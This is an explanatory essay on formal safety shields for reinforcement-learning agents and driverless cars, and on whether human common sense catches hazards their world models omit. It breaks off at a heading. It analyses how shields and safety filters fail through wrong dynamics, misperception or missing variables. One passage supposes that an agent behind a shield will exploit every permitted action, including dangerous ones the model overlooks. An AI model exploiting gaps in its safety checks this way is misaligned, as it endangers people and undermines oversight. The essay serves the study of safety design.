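# Human Common Sense and Formal Safety Shields: Who Recognises Unforeseen Hazards?

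## The claim that people see dangers a safety model leaves out

A formal safety shield is software that blocks or replaces any action by an automated system that would break a safety rule, according to a mathematical model. Researchers have built shields for computer games, robots and cars. A shield does not protect against dangers that its model omits or misrepresents. A common reply is that people can notice these dangers. An ordinary adult knows a great deal about objects, animals, children and local customs, and so may recognise a hazard that no engineer thought to write down. Three street scenes illustrate this claim.

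A driver who sees an object in the lane has to infer what it is made of, whether it will move and who would get hurt, and its outline alone isn't enough to tell. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives examples in The Next Web's *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021), a reprint of an essay she wrote for Aeon. People drive over a torn paper bag, steer round broken glass, stop for a dog, and keep driving towards pigeons because pigeons fly away. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous driving where driverless cars still have some catching up to do* adds the harder case of a person carrying a large box or wearing a costume. A fixed list of hazards could include "dog" and "glass" but have no entry for a person in a costume. A broader entry, "any object in the lane", would cover that person but would also make the car stop for every paper bag.

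In another example, a ball rolls out from between two parked cars. The ball is harmless, but a person is supposed to infer that a child is running after it, out of sight, and slow down before the child appears. Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* (2019) gives the similar example of an ice-cream truck at the roadside, which draws children from places the driver cannot see. A list of hazards compiled from the things cars hit would include the child but might well leave out the ball and the truck.

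Formal models can account for hidden children. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) names a child behind a parked car as one of the cases its rules must handle. But if the car must assume the worst about every place it cannot see, it can never pull out of a side road past a building, because a very fast vehicle might always be coming from behind it. The rules therefore allow the car certain "reasonable assumptions" about other road users. On most days, such an assumption is fine for a row of parked cars. A ball rolling into the road is a sign that it may be false today, but the model can use that sign only if somebody has written it in.

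In the last scene, residents have closed a street with two wheelie bins, a plank and a hand-lettered sign, perhaps because a water main has burst further along. A person is supposed to infer that somebody put these objects there to keep cars out, for a reason that may not be visible yet. A car may have room to drive between the bins, and doing so would break no rule against collisions. Official closures are easier to formalise than this one, which sends no electronic notice. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that, under rules California adopted in April 2026, driverless cars must stay out of a declared emergency zone and must leave if they are already inside. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* ties the state's requirements for "emergency geofencing messages", electronic notices of a boundary, to a 2024 statute.

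### Shields, world models and common sense

Much of the work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, picks an action, receives a reward and a new observation from its environment, and over many rounds learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that this process doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent has to try actions to find out what they do. A shield can provide a guarantee by giving the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or by checking the action the agent has chosen and replacing it with a safe one if necessary.

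Engineers compute the shield from a safety specification and a world model. The specification states what must never happen, or may happen only with a small probability. The world model is a simplified description of states, actions and their consequences. The article's running example is a delivery drone on a grid. The states are cells, the actions are the four compass directions, wind sometimes pushes the drone into the wrong cell, and the specification is that the drone must not crash into a building. To keep the computation manageable, engineers drop features they consider irrelevant to safety, such as temperature. If they drop the wrong feature, they create an out-of-model hazard, which is a danger that depends on something the world model lacks or represents wrongly. According to the article, a shield can keep the drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that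 a vision system has classified an object correctly, and it gives no protection against a dangerous state that the model marks as harmless.

Unlike a small grid, which is a closed world, a street is an open world, where nobody can list every possible object and event in advance. Developers have long accepted this. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, July 2015* (2016) says that teaching a car to handle every possible situation is not feasible. Developers could try to make the world more predictable instead. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes and mocks a proposal that they work with government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate" rather than build AI that can cope with someone on a pogo stick in the road. Such a request would still leave streets unpredictable, because toddlers and dogs can't be relied on to follow it.

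Common-sense knowledge is the broad everyday knowledge of objects, people and customs that most adults share. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* gives two more precise definitions from the history of AI. For Douglas Lenat and colleagues, common sense is what an encyclopedia's writers would assume readers already know, for instance that an object cannot be in two places at once. For John McCarthy, a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. A driver in the road scenes needs both Lenat's stock of facts and McCarthy's ability to draw on it, because knowing that children chase balls helps only if the driver thinks of it on seeing a ball.

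Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words or rules. Mitchell thinks that much, perhaps most, of common sense is tacit, and that this is a major and possibly fatal obstacle to programs that try to catalogue it. This is a disputed philosophical claim, but if she is right, designers cannot close the gap in a world model just by writing more down. She has since changed her view of what machines can learn without a catalogue. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she says she never dreamed that training on human language and images could take AI as far as it has. She still thinks real-world jobs are much more open-ended than the benchmark tasks on which AI systems do well.

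### Four abilities inside one claim

The claim that people recognise danger covers at least four abilities: noticing the clue, interpreting it correctly, acting in time, and not raising so many false alarms that the system becomes useless. A person can have any of these and lack the others, so each needs a separate test.

Whether drivers notice a hazard depends on where they are looking and what they are paying attention to. Knowing how children behave doesn't help a driver who is looking at a phone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that drivers often defend themselves after an accident by saying they could not see the victim, and that this is often true, sometimes because the driver was careless and sometimes because a parked car blocked the view.

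People can notice a danger and still misjudge it. *Robusto-2* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about street scenes, put to both people and vision-language models, which are AI models that can describe a scene and answer questions about it. One question is whether pedestrians can safely cross a particular street in Lima. One answer is yes, because the cars are slow enough for drivers to react and pedestrians in Peru rarely follow the rules anyway. Another is no, because there is no designated crossing and traffic is approaching. Both answers take account of the traffic but reach opposite conclusions. A single clip proves little, but this one suggests that some of what passes for common sense varies from place to place.

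Downes, in *How do you teach a car that a snowman won’t walk across*, objects more bluntly to Mitchell's examples, calling shared core knowledge a myth and saying that a driver who trusts common sense enough to plough through a pile of leaves is the sort who has accidents. This seems fair, within limits, because a driver can feel equally confident whether or not something is under the leaves.

A person or system has to infer that a child may follow a rolling ball early enough to act on it. *Planning Automated Driving with Accident Experience Referencing and Common-sense Inferencing* (2023) reports an experiment in which a language model trained on a database of everyday inferences was given a description of a rolling ball. The model's inferences included that someone had thrown a football beforehand and that a car would hit it afterwards. Computing them took five to six seconds on a mid-range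 processor, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 70 to 80 metres. The model and the hardware are old, so the figure is no guide to current systems. Adams, in *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem*, thinks that programming a car to expect the child is easy and that programming its response is the tricky part.

False alarms get the least attention in popular versions of the claim. A driver who brakes for every leaf will rarely miss a hazard, but the needless braking will cause some. A test that counted only the hazards caught would therefore favour the most nervous observers. Mitchell wrote that self-driving cars were liable to brake hard for obstacles no human would stop for, and that the most common accident involving them was a human driver hitting them from behind. The same trade-off appears in reinforcement learning. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues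 (2017) trained a classifier to imitate a person who blocked a game-playing agent's catastrophic moves. With a very low threshold for blocking, the classifier misses few catastrophes but also blocks many harmless moves, so their method starts with a low threshold and raises it until the agent can learn the game.

### Driver, supervisor, adviser, designer

The "people" in the claim have four different jobs. A driver controls the vehicle from moment to moment. A supervisor watches a system that is doing the work and stands ready to resume control, which is called a takeover. A remote adviser gives information or advice from a distance to a driverless vehicle, which still drives itself. A designer writes the world model and the specification months or years before the hazard appears.

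The standard terms for these roles on the road come from J3016, a document by the engineering body SAE International that defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the person supervises constantly. At Level 3, the system may hand control back but gives an inattentive person some time to get ready, and at Level 4 it must drive without human help within its intended operating conditions, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021). The revision that article describes also introduced "remote assistance" and "remote driving" as separate terms.

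These labels can mislead anyone who wants to know how well people perform. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016) classifies the Level 2 supervisor as a driver. It bases a person's role on what the design expects of them, whatever they actually do, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver. This is a sensible way to allocate duties, but it is not evidence that anyone is watching the road.

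Saunders and colleagues describe what an overseer needs to succeed. Theirs watched every frame of a video game for four and a half hours, with the game slowed down to suit human reactions. They chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, so the overseer only had to recognise that one was imminent and supply a safe move. They rule out tasks that are inherently too fast for a person to intervene. Traffic cannot be slowed down as the game was, and they acknowledge that some road hazards meet these conditions and others do not.

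A remote adviser who looks at the camera feed only after the vehicle requests help may interpret the bins and the plank correctly, but the vehicle must first detect that something is odd. If it detects nothing odd and drives on, the adviser has no chance to recognise the hazard.

The designer has plenty of time but cannot see the actual scene. For *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), developers wrote common-sense driving rules by hand, as logical statements from which a program computes each decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express everyday judgement in numbers. For a pedestrian standing on a residential road, they assume a response time of half a second and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 metres per second squared. In that half second the pedestrian moves 25 centimetres and reaches 1 metre per second, and stopping takes another 25 centimetres, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle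 with a radius of 50 centimetres. They also assume that, on some roads with pavements, a car need not allow for a pedestrian suddenly running out. Many formal models therefore already contain human common sense, as assumptions that somebody made in advance. Saunders and colleagues doubt that this can go far enough, because hand-written rules do not scale to settings where accidents are diverse.

Evidence about people in one job may not apply to people in another. Even if alert drivers spot the ball in an experiment, a supervisor might miss it after an hour of uneventful riding. Similarly, we can't conclude that a designer could have foreseen a closed street because a remote adviser handles it well.

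### Why most of the evidence comes from driving

People and machines both drive enormous distances on the same streets, among hazards that most adults can judge. Regulators also require companies to disclose what happens. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces wider collision reporting and a requirement to supply data on miles travelled, which is needed to calculate a collision rate. Few other uses of automation leave a comparable public record, although aviation and reinforcement learning contribute some evidence.

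Several kinds of evidence are available. Theory can show what a shield guarantees if its model is right, and which failures no shield can rule out. Experiments can isolate one ability, such as noticing, under controlled conditions, usually with staged hazards. Crash statistics can show how often harm occurs and what investigators recorded about it, but they omit hazards that people handled without a crash. Incident reports can establish that a particular failure happened and how, but not how common it is. Operating records can show how often people stepped in, but not how many of those interventions were necessary.

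Fatal accidents are rare, which limits what counting them can show. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of one at about one in a million per hour of human driving, so a claim to match human drivers would need at least a million hours of driving, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Even that would be weak evidence, because they prove that a car with exactly this accident rate would have at least a 13.5 per cent chance of completing those hours without a fatal accident, and the true figure is close to 37 per cent. Disengagements, the occasions on which a safety driver takes over from a test vehicle, are easier to count because they are far more frequent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn against relying on them, since a car tested on quiet roads can drive many miles without one and still be unsafe in heavy traffic.

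## What a formal shield guarantees in theory, and where the guarantee stops

A shield's guarantee is a mathematical result about its world model. Within that model, some shields ensure that even an agent that picks its actions at random will never enter a forbidden state. Whether the guarantee holds on a real street depends on how well the model matches the street, which no calculation inside the model can determine.

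### How engineers compute a shield

Engineers first choose the state variables, the features that distinguish one situation from another. For the delivery drone on its grid, the only variable is the cell it occupies. For a car, the variables might be its speed, its lane and the distance to the nearest vehicle. The engineers then write a transition model, which gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. They also write a safety specification, for example that the drone must not hit a building within its next 20 moves. A program uses the model and the specification to compute the risk of each action in each state, and the shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

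Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* as

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × m(*s′*, *h* − 1)

The sum runs over every possible next state *s′*, and P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the model's probability of reaching that state. The horizon *h* is the number of steps the specification covers. The term m(*s′*, *h* − 1) is the lowest probability, across all ways of acting, of breaking the rule in the remaining steps. The shield permits the action if risk(*s*, *a*) is at most the threshold ε.

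Suppose the drone has a building immediately to its east, and the wind blows it into the building on 5% of its moves north. Flying east has a risk of 100%. Flying north has a 5% risk of an immediate crash, plus 95% of whatever risk remains in the next cell. If no risk remains there, the total is 5%, and a shield with a 5% threshold permits the move. If the next cell is just as exposed, the total is 5% + 0.95 × 5%, or 9.75%, and the shield blocks it. In some states every action is above the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's software then permits the least risky one, so the threshold does not limit the risk of every permitted move.

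A pre-shield lists the permitted actions before the agent chooses, and a post-shield corrects the agent's choice afterwards. Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, while post-shields work with any controller, including one that is already trained. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) that a post-shield must stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield corrects. Both kinds rely on the same modelled risks, so neither kind protects against a hazard missing from the model.

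### Absolute and probabilistic guarantees

Engineers can also leave out probabilities and treat the environment as an opponent that always makes the most harmful move the model allows. The program marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the opponent could force the system into a marked state whatever the agent does. It repeats the second step until it finds no more states to mark. If the model is right, a shield that keeps the agent in the unmarked states guarantees that the system never breaks the rule.

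Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. In the worst case, three seconds of inflow add 6 litres, which would bring 93 litres to 99 but 94 litres to the full 100. The shield's main advantage over an alarm that sounds at 100 litres is that it acts before anything has gone wrong.

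A shield often cannot guarantee absolute safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. Assuming they never fail is too optimistic, but assuming they may fail at any moment leaves the agent with almost no safe actions. A probabilistic shield accepts a small risk instead.

Even with a perfect model, an agent can exceed the risk limit by taking only actions that the shield accepts. The same article describes a chain of states, each offering a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster, and a specification that limits the total risk over four steps to 10%. The kind of probabilistic shield that the article adopts checks only whether the agent could still meet the limit by acting safely from now on. It ignores risks that the agent has already survived, so it permits the dangerous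 action at all four steps. An agent that takes it every time has a 34% chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴). Stricter shields can count past risks, but they tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

### Three ways for the model to be wrong

Könighofer and four colleagues, several of whom helped to invent shields for reinforcement learning, state the central limit in the key points printed with *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (*Communications of the ACM*, November 2025): "The guarantees provided by the shield are always relative to the world model." This limit follows from the way the proof works.

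The water tank shows three ways a shield can fail when its model doesn't match reality. First, suppose the mains pressure rises and the open valve lets in 3 litres a second. Opening it at 93 litres now brings the total to 102 litres after three seconds, and the shield doesn't prevent the overflow because the model has the wrong dynamics. Second, suppose the gauge sticks at 60 litres while the tank fills to 95. The model's dynamics are correct, but perception gives the shield the wrong state, so it permits an action that is safe at 60 litres but not at 95. Third, suppose a maintenance worker has climbed into the tank to clean it. The gauge works and the water flows as expected, but the model has no variable for a person in the tank, so the shield permits opening the valve as long as the water level stays within its limits.

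In the risk formula, a missing variable makes the state *s* too coarse, and wrong dynamics make the probabilities P wrong. Perception comes in earlier, through code that turns each observation into a state of the model, which Pranger and Könighofer call the translation function. The user has to write this function, and the guarantee depends on it as much as on anything else.

Some of these mistakes are much easier to discover than others. When water rises faster than the model allows, the readings contradict the model, and an engineer could use the contradiction as a warning. Alshiekh and colleagues instead count the game as won for the shield when the environment does something the model rules out. They call the resulting state a "paradise state", and the shield forbids no action from then on. They reason that a shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model. This is reasonable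 in a proof, but a real tank would need a fallback, such as closing the valve and calling somebody.

If a worker is in the tank, every reading may still stay within its expected range until the harm is done. A second gauge would catch the stuck one, and better measurements would correct the inflow, but more readings of the same variables won't reveal a variable that nobody included. Engineers can add out-of-distribution detection or a language model that flags odd scenes, but the shield's proof doesn't cover either one. The improvised road closure and the rolling ball are also cases of a missing variable. The person in a costume is more likely to be a perception problem, since any sensible model of a street has a variable for pedestrians.

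### A worked example: right on average, wrong at the closure

This invented example uses risks far higher than those on a real street to keep the arithmetic simple. A car approaches a junction and can proceed or stop. Its shield blocks any action with a risk above 5%. On 1% of approaches, residents have improvised a closure, and proceeding has a 20% chance of causing an accident. On the other 99%, the chance is 1.8%.

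The engineers did not think of improvised closures, so their model has only one state for "approaching the junction". They estimate that state's risk from a large and perfectly representative set of past approaches. Their estimate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1.8%, or about 2%.

| Situation | Share of approaches | True risk of proceeding | Shield without a closure variable | Shield with a closure variable |
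|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvised closure | 1% | 20% | Computes 2%, permits | Computes 20%, blocks |
| No closure | 99% | 1.8% | Computes 2%, permits | Computes 1.8%, permits |

The shield without the variable permits the car to proceed everywhere, including at closures, where the risk is four times the threshold. Testing the model against the accident record would not expose the mistake, because 10,000 approaches would produce about 198 accidents, almost exactly the 200 expected at a 2% risk. A tester would have to separate the approaches with closures from the rest, which requires somebody to suspect already that closures matter.

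More data of the same kind would only make the 2% estimate more precise. If closures became more common, the average risk would rise, but it would pass 5% only when closures were present on nearly 18% of approaches. The shield would then block the car at every approach, including the 82% where proceeding is fine.

In this example, only about 20 of the 198 accidents happen at closures, so a person who recognised every closure and stopped safely would prevent about a tenth of the total. A person who recognised half of the closures would prevent about 10 accidents, but causing 10 others by misjudging ordinary approaches would cancel that benefit. Recognising the rare hazard protects anyone behind the bins, but it may change the overall accident rate very little.

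### Treating everything unidentified as an obstacle

A defender of shields can reply that the engineers' task is easier than this suggests, because a shield only needs to treat anything it cannot identify as an obstacle and keep the car from hitting it. It doesn't need to identify two bins and a plank as a road closure. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page has a rule that likewise doesn't depend on what the object is. If an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car must avoid it, even by crossing a lane line, as long as this doesn't cause another crash.

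This reply works for many popular examples. A person in a costume, a sofa fallen off a lorry and an escaped ostrich are all solid objects in the lane, and a shield that leaves room for them is safe without identifying them. Shields can also handle unknown intentions. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the engineers assume that a second drone is trying to hit the first. The guarantee then holds whatever the second drone does, because the worst case covers every other case.

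But the worst case still needs bounds. The second drone can make only the moves that the grid model allows. For an unidentified object on a road, engineers must decide how fast it might start moving, and the sensible answer depends on what the object is. A paper bag and a crouching toddler may be about the same size. If engineers assume that either might dash into the car's path, the car has to crawl past the bag, but if they assume that both will stay put, it may hit the toddler.

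Floodwater is a harder case because it may look like a smooth, flat surface where the model predicts road. If the perception system mislabels it as road, a rule about unidentified objects never applies. Engineers could add a rule to stop for every wet or reflective surface, but that would make the car useless in the rain. The danger depends on the water's depth, which a person usually estimates from cues such as the height of a kerb or a half-submerged fence.

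Correct identification is not enough for social signals. The model can accurately represent a resident with a raised palm as a stationary pedestrian on the pavement, outside the lane, and still permit the car to drive past at a safe distance. It can also represent two bins accurately and permit the car to drive through a wide gap between them. The reply works if the plank blocks the lane, because the car will stop for it, but fails if the residents have only leaned a hand-lettered sign against one of the bins. A car could stop for every sign it cannot interpret, but it would then also stop for lost-cat notices and garage sale signs.

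Sensors cannot detect a hidden child, so the rule for unidentified objects must also cover unseen places. Assuming the worst about every unseen place would restrict driving too much. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, therefore replaces the worst case with a "reasonable assumption", which for hidden vehicles is a limit on their speed. A car leaving a side road can then approach the junction slowly enough to stay safe from any vehicle within that limit. If the hidden vehicle is faster, the rules attribute the dangerous situation to its unreasonable speed.

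This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it does not necessarily prevent the crash. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) criticises RSS as primarily a way to exclude responsibility, which provides no argument that unreasonable risk is absent. A car can follow every rule and still hit someone who acts in ways that are unreasonable under the rules, as small children often do.

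RSS can also be very cautious about pedestrians. According to the same paper, one of its criteria is that the car stops accelerating as soon as a pedestrian becomes visible. By the paper's calculation, RSS may require speeds below 10 km/h near places hidden from the car's sensors, even before anybody appears. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a child could step out 2 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at no more than about 10 km/h. With 20 metres of clear road, it could travel at 46 km/h. A 500-metre street lined with parked cars would take three minutes at 10 km/h, instead of one minute at 30 km/h.

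Some people would accept driving that slowly near a school, but few would accept it on every street with parked cars, and other drivers would start to overtake. A clue such as the rolling ball makes most of the slow driving unnecessary, because the driver can slow down where the clue appears and drive at a normal speed elsewhere. A variable for the closure has the same effect at the invented junction.

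Too much caution can also lower an agent's reward or even leave it unprotected. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone whose shield tolerates no risk flies all the way round a building and earns a lower reward, while shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% let it pass between the buildings. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) reports a more serious problem with an older method, which treats a state as unsafe if any action there could lead to harm. In many situations that method found no safe action, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield. Cars face a similar problem because stopping also carries a risk, and stopping for a paper bag on a motorway may be the most dangerous option available.

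The reply therefore works for solid objects in the lane, which probably make up a large share of the hazards that people call unforeseeable. It works much less well for dangerous surfaces, hazards that depend on what something means, and places out of sight, so those are the cases where common sense would have to add something.

### Shields with partial, growing or learned models

Researchers have tried several ways to make shields rely less on a complete, hand-written model. Each helps to some extent, but most give up part of the guarantee.

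*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield for an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. The shield tracks every state the world could be in, given what the agent has observed and done, and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. The engineers do not need to know how likely each transition is, but their model must include every transition that can happen in reality. Carr and colleagues write that if this requirement is relaxed, a shield with the same hard guarantee is in general impossible. The model may also include transitions that never happen, if the rule is simply to avoid certain states. In one of their examples, switching on a light is safe unless there is a gas leak. The shield can allow for an undetected leak as long as the model includes gas leaks.

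This result helps identify which modelling errors are serious. Wrong probabilities don't affect an absolute guarantee, but leaving out a possible event invalidates its proof. Both errors matter for a probabilistic guarantee.

Dynamic shielding, the method of Waga and colleagues, needs no prior model because it builds one from the agent's experience during training, and it keeps updating the shield. It treats two situations as the same if they have produced similar results for long enough, so it can block some harmful actions that the agent has never tried. In a simulated car race, dynamic shielding reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77% compared with no shield. In a small grid world with two robots, the number fell only from about 6,996 to 5,623.

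The shield designed by Waga and colleagues permits actions whose outcomes it has no record of, because blocking everything untried would prevent the agent from learning. It therefore offers little protection the first time a new kind of hazard appears, unless the hazard resembles an old one. Waga and colleagues prove that their method is safe "in the limit", after the agent has explored enough to produce a correct model. This guarantee is reasonable for a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

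In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) describe latent shielding, which replaces the hand-written model with a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next. Before each action, the software simulates several possible futures and overrides the action if too many of them end in a violation. If it finds no safe alternative, it takes a random action. The researchers leave the shield off at the start of training, because a poor model might label everything unsafe and stop the agent from learning anything. They acknowledge that the method loses the formal guarantees of earlier shields, although it reduced unsafe behaviour in their experiments.

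Latent shielding could help with the missing variable, because a neural network might learn to distinguish closed streets from open ones without anybody having named the difference. But it needs examples, and the environment has to signal during training when a violation has occurred. At the invented junction, only one approach in 500 leads to an accident at a closure. The network would need enough of these accidents in its training to connect them with bins and planks, and would then have to recognise a closure that residents build from traffic cones and a sofa.

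The newest tools make shields easier to use and understand, but they still need a model from another source. TempestPy, the library that Pranger and Könighofer released in 2026, lets programmers add a shield to standard reinforcement-learning software with a few lines of code. Pranger and Könighofer say that building a faithful model remains a "formidable challenge". For their own grid games, they generate the model automatically from the game's definition, so the two match by construction and the user does not have to write a translation function. This works because programmers defined everything in the game, whereas a real street has no such definition. The software also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems.

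In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness of shields, that people can't read them. Their shield for a simulated three-lane highway is a table with 232,216 entries. They summarise it in a 57-node decision tree that sorts situations by risk, and in further trees, averaging about 45 nodes, that show which actions the shield permits and why. In a game on a frozen lake, the explanation for a forbidden move lists the sequences of slips that together have an 8% chance of ending in a hole, above the 7.5% limit.

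These explanations come from the same world model as the shield, so they can never include a hazard that the model lacks. They might still help a person find one. For a two-lane version of the highway, the trees refer only to things like distances, lanes and neighbouring vehicles. A reader with some experience of roads could notice that they leave out the condition of the surface and a police officer's signals. That person would be using common sense during design, with plenty of time to think. Rieder and colleagues measured the size of their trees but left testing whether people understand them to future work.

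## The theoretical argument from tacit knowledge

Someone who reads a shield's decision trees and notices that they leave out a police officer's signals is using knowledge that never went into the model. The case for relying on people turns this kind of observation into a general argument:

1. In an open world, nobody can list every hazard in advance.
2. People have broad knowledge of the world that they cannot fully write down.
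3. A formal model contains only what somebody has written down.
4. Therefore, people will recognise some hazards that a formal model cannot represent.

As worded, the conclusion is very weak, because one person who recognises one odd hazard is enough to make it true. But a company deciding whether to employ a supervisor needs to know whether people recognise such hazards often and in time, and whether a machine could learn to do the same. The premises also come from writers who disagreed with one another, which matters most for premise 2.

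### Why the list of hazards never ends

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a version of the problem in formal logic, called the frame problem. A program reasoning in logic must be told what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Moving a box does not change the colour of the walls, but the program cannot conclude this unless its rules imply it. With 100 facts and 20 actions, a programmer might have to write up to 2,000 statements about what stays the same. Logicians later found compact ways to write these statements, and a shield's transition model avoids most of the difficulty because it specifies the whole next state.

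McCarthy's related "qualification problem", which concerns the conditions under which an action works, is closer to the argument about hazards. In a well-known puzzle, missionaries and cannibals cross a river by boat. The boat is useful only if it has oars, does not leak and so on, and somebody can always add another condition. McCarthy proposed that a program should assume nothing is abnormal unless its facts imply otherwise. A program that detected a rolling ball would therefore keep assuming that no child is hidden nearby unless its facts connected balls with children.

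Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus made a similar point in their 2015 review, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. A small number of situations come up constantly, while a great many others are each very rare but together are common. One of their examples is a cat that runs in front of a cleaning robot. The robot should not run the cat over, sweep it up or put it away on a shelf. An engineer might think of forbidding the first two, but probably not the third.

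*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) takes the premise furthest. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty, to which nobody can attach odds. Lehman and colleagues argue that the mathematics of machine learning covers only risk. Researchers can train an agent to withstand noisy sensors or changes in its surroundings, but they have to choose the kinds of noise and change beforehand. Even methods meant to teach an agent "how to learn" rely on a range of tasks that researchers have specified.

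They also warn that optimising against known risks can increase unknown ones. An aeroplane that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination has a slight advantage on normal flights but far fewer options when something goes wrong. A shield could create a similar problem, because an agent that earns its reward behind one has an incentive to use every action the shield permits, including any that are dangerous for reasons missing from the model.

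Premise 1 seems sound, although some economists reject Knight's distinction. Lehman and colleagues quote Milton Friedman, who held that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Engineers could follow him and reserve, say, 1% for "something we haven't thought of". This would be honest but wouldn't help a shield much, because the shield could not calculate whether braking or swerving is safer in a state about which it has no other information.

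### Two kinds of unwritten knowledge

The claim that people cannot write down everything they know comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he put it as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book, he noted that cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, along a curve that depends on their speed and lean. Few cyclists know the formula for this curve, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

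Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, turned this into an objection to rule-based machines. A rule does not specify when it applies. A second rule could specify that, but it would need a third, and so on. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress by grasping a situation as a whole. He and his brother Stuart gave the example of driving, where learners change gear at a speed their instructor has given them and experienced drivers change by feel. On this view, a good driver's response to an odd scene does not come from having more rules, so adding rules to a machine would not reproduce it.

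The street scenes need only a weaker claim. Once somebody raises the subject, people can easily write down that a child may follow a ball, or that bins across a street may mean that residents have closed it. But they can't list all such facts in advance, because there are too many and most never come up. This knowledge is unlisted, whereas the cyclist's balance is hard to put into words at all. People who make the argument usually call both "tacit", but the difference matters to engineers, who can obtain unlisted knowledge by asking better questions.

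*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports a case in which better questions also worked for knowledge that seemed hard to put into words. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A training programme then taught these cues to new nurses.

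Kahneman and Klein also recommend the premortem, a method that shield designers could use. A project team imagines that its plan has already failed and takes two minutes to write down all the reasons why. A team that did this for the invented junction might well think of improvised closures. The exercise would still miss other things, but it would show that some of the gap between people and models exists only because nobody has asked people what could go wrong.

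Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque define common sense in *Machines like Us* (2022) as the ability to use ordinary, everyday knowledge effectively to achieve ordinary, practical goals. They support the part of premise 2 that says people have such knowledge and that it is very broad. But, like McCarthy, they want to give machines much of it in explicit form. Polanyi and Dreyfus, who support the other part of premise 2, give reasons to expect that project to fail, so anyone who cites all of them for the premise is drawing on both sides of an old disagreement.

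### What goes into a formal model

Premise 3 is true of a model that engineers write by hand. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, discuss safety filters, which, like shields, monitor a system's actions and change those that could lead to harm. They write that "hand-engineered representations" and models of human behaviour that ignore context have limited such methods so far. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends taking a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave. A safety filter should change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. To do this, it would need to contain the fact that metal is dangerous in a microwave, and nobody can write out all such facts.

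Bajcsy and Fisac see a solution in generative AI, whose models learn general representations from enormous amounts of human text and video. A filter built on such a model could contain facts that no engineer had written down, so premise 3 would be false of it. Their paper is a research agenda that describes several of the necessary steps as open problems. A learned model also usually lacks the formal guarantee, as latent shielding showed. Premise 3 therefore holds best for the shields with the strongest formal guarantees.

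### The ball in numbers

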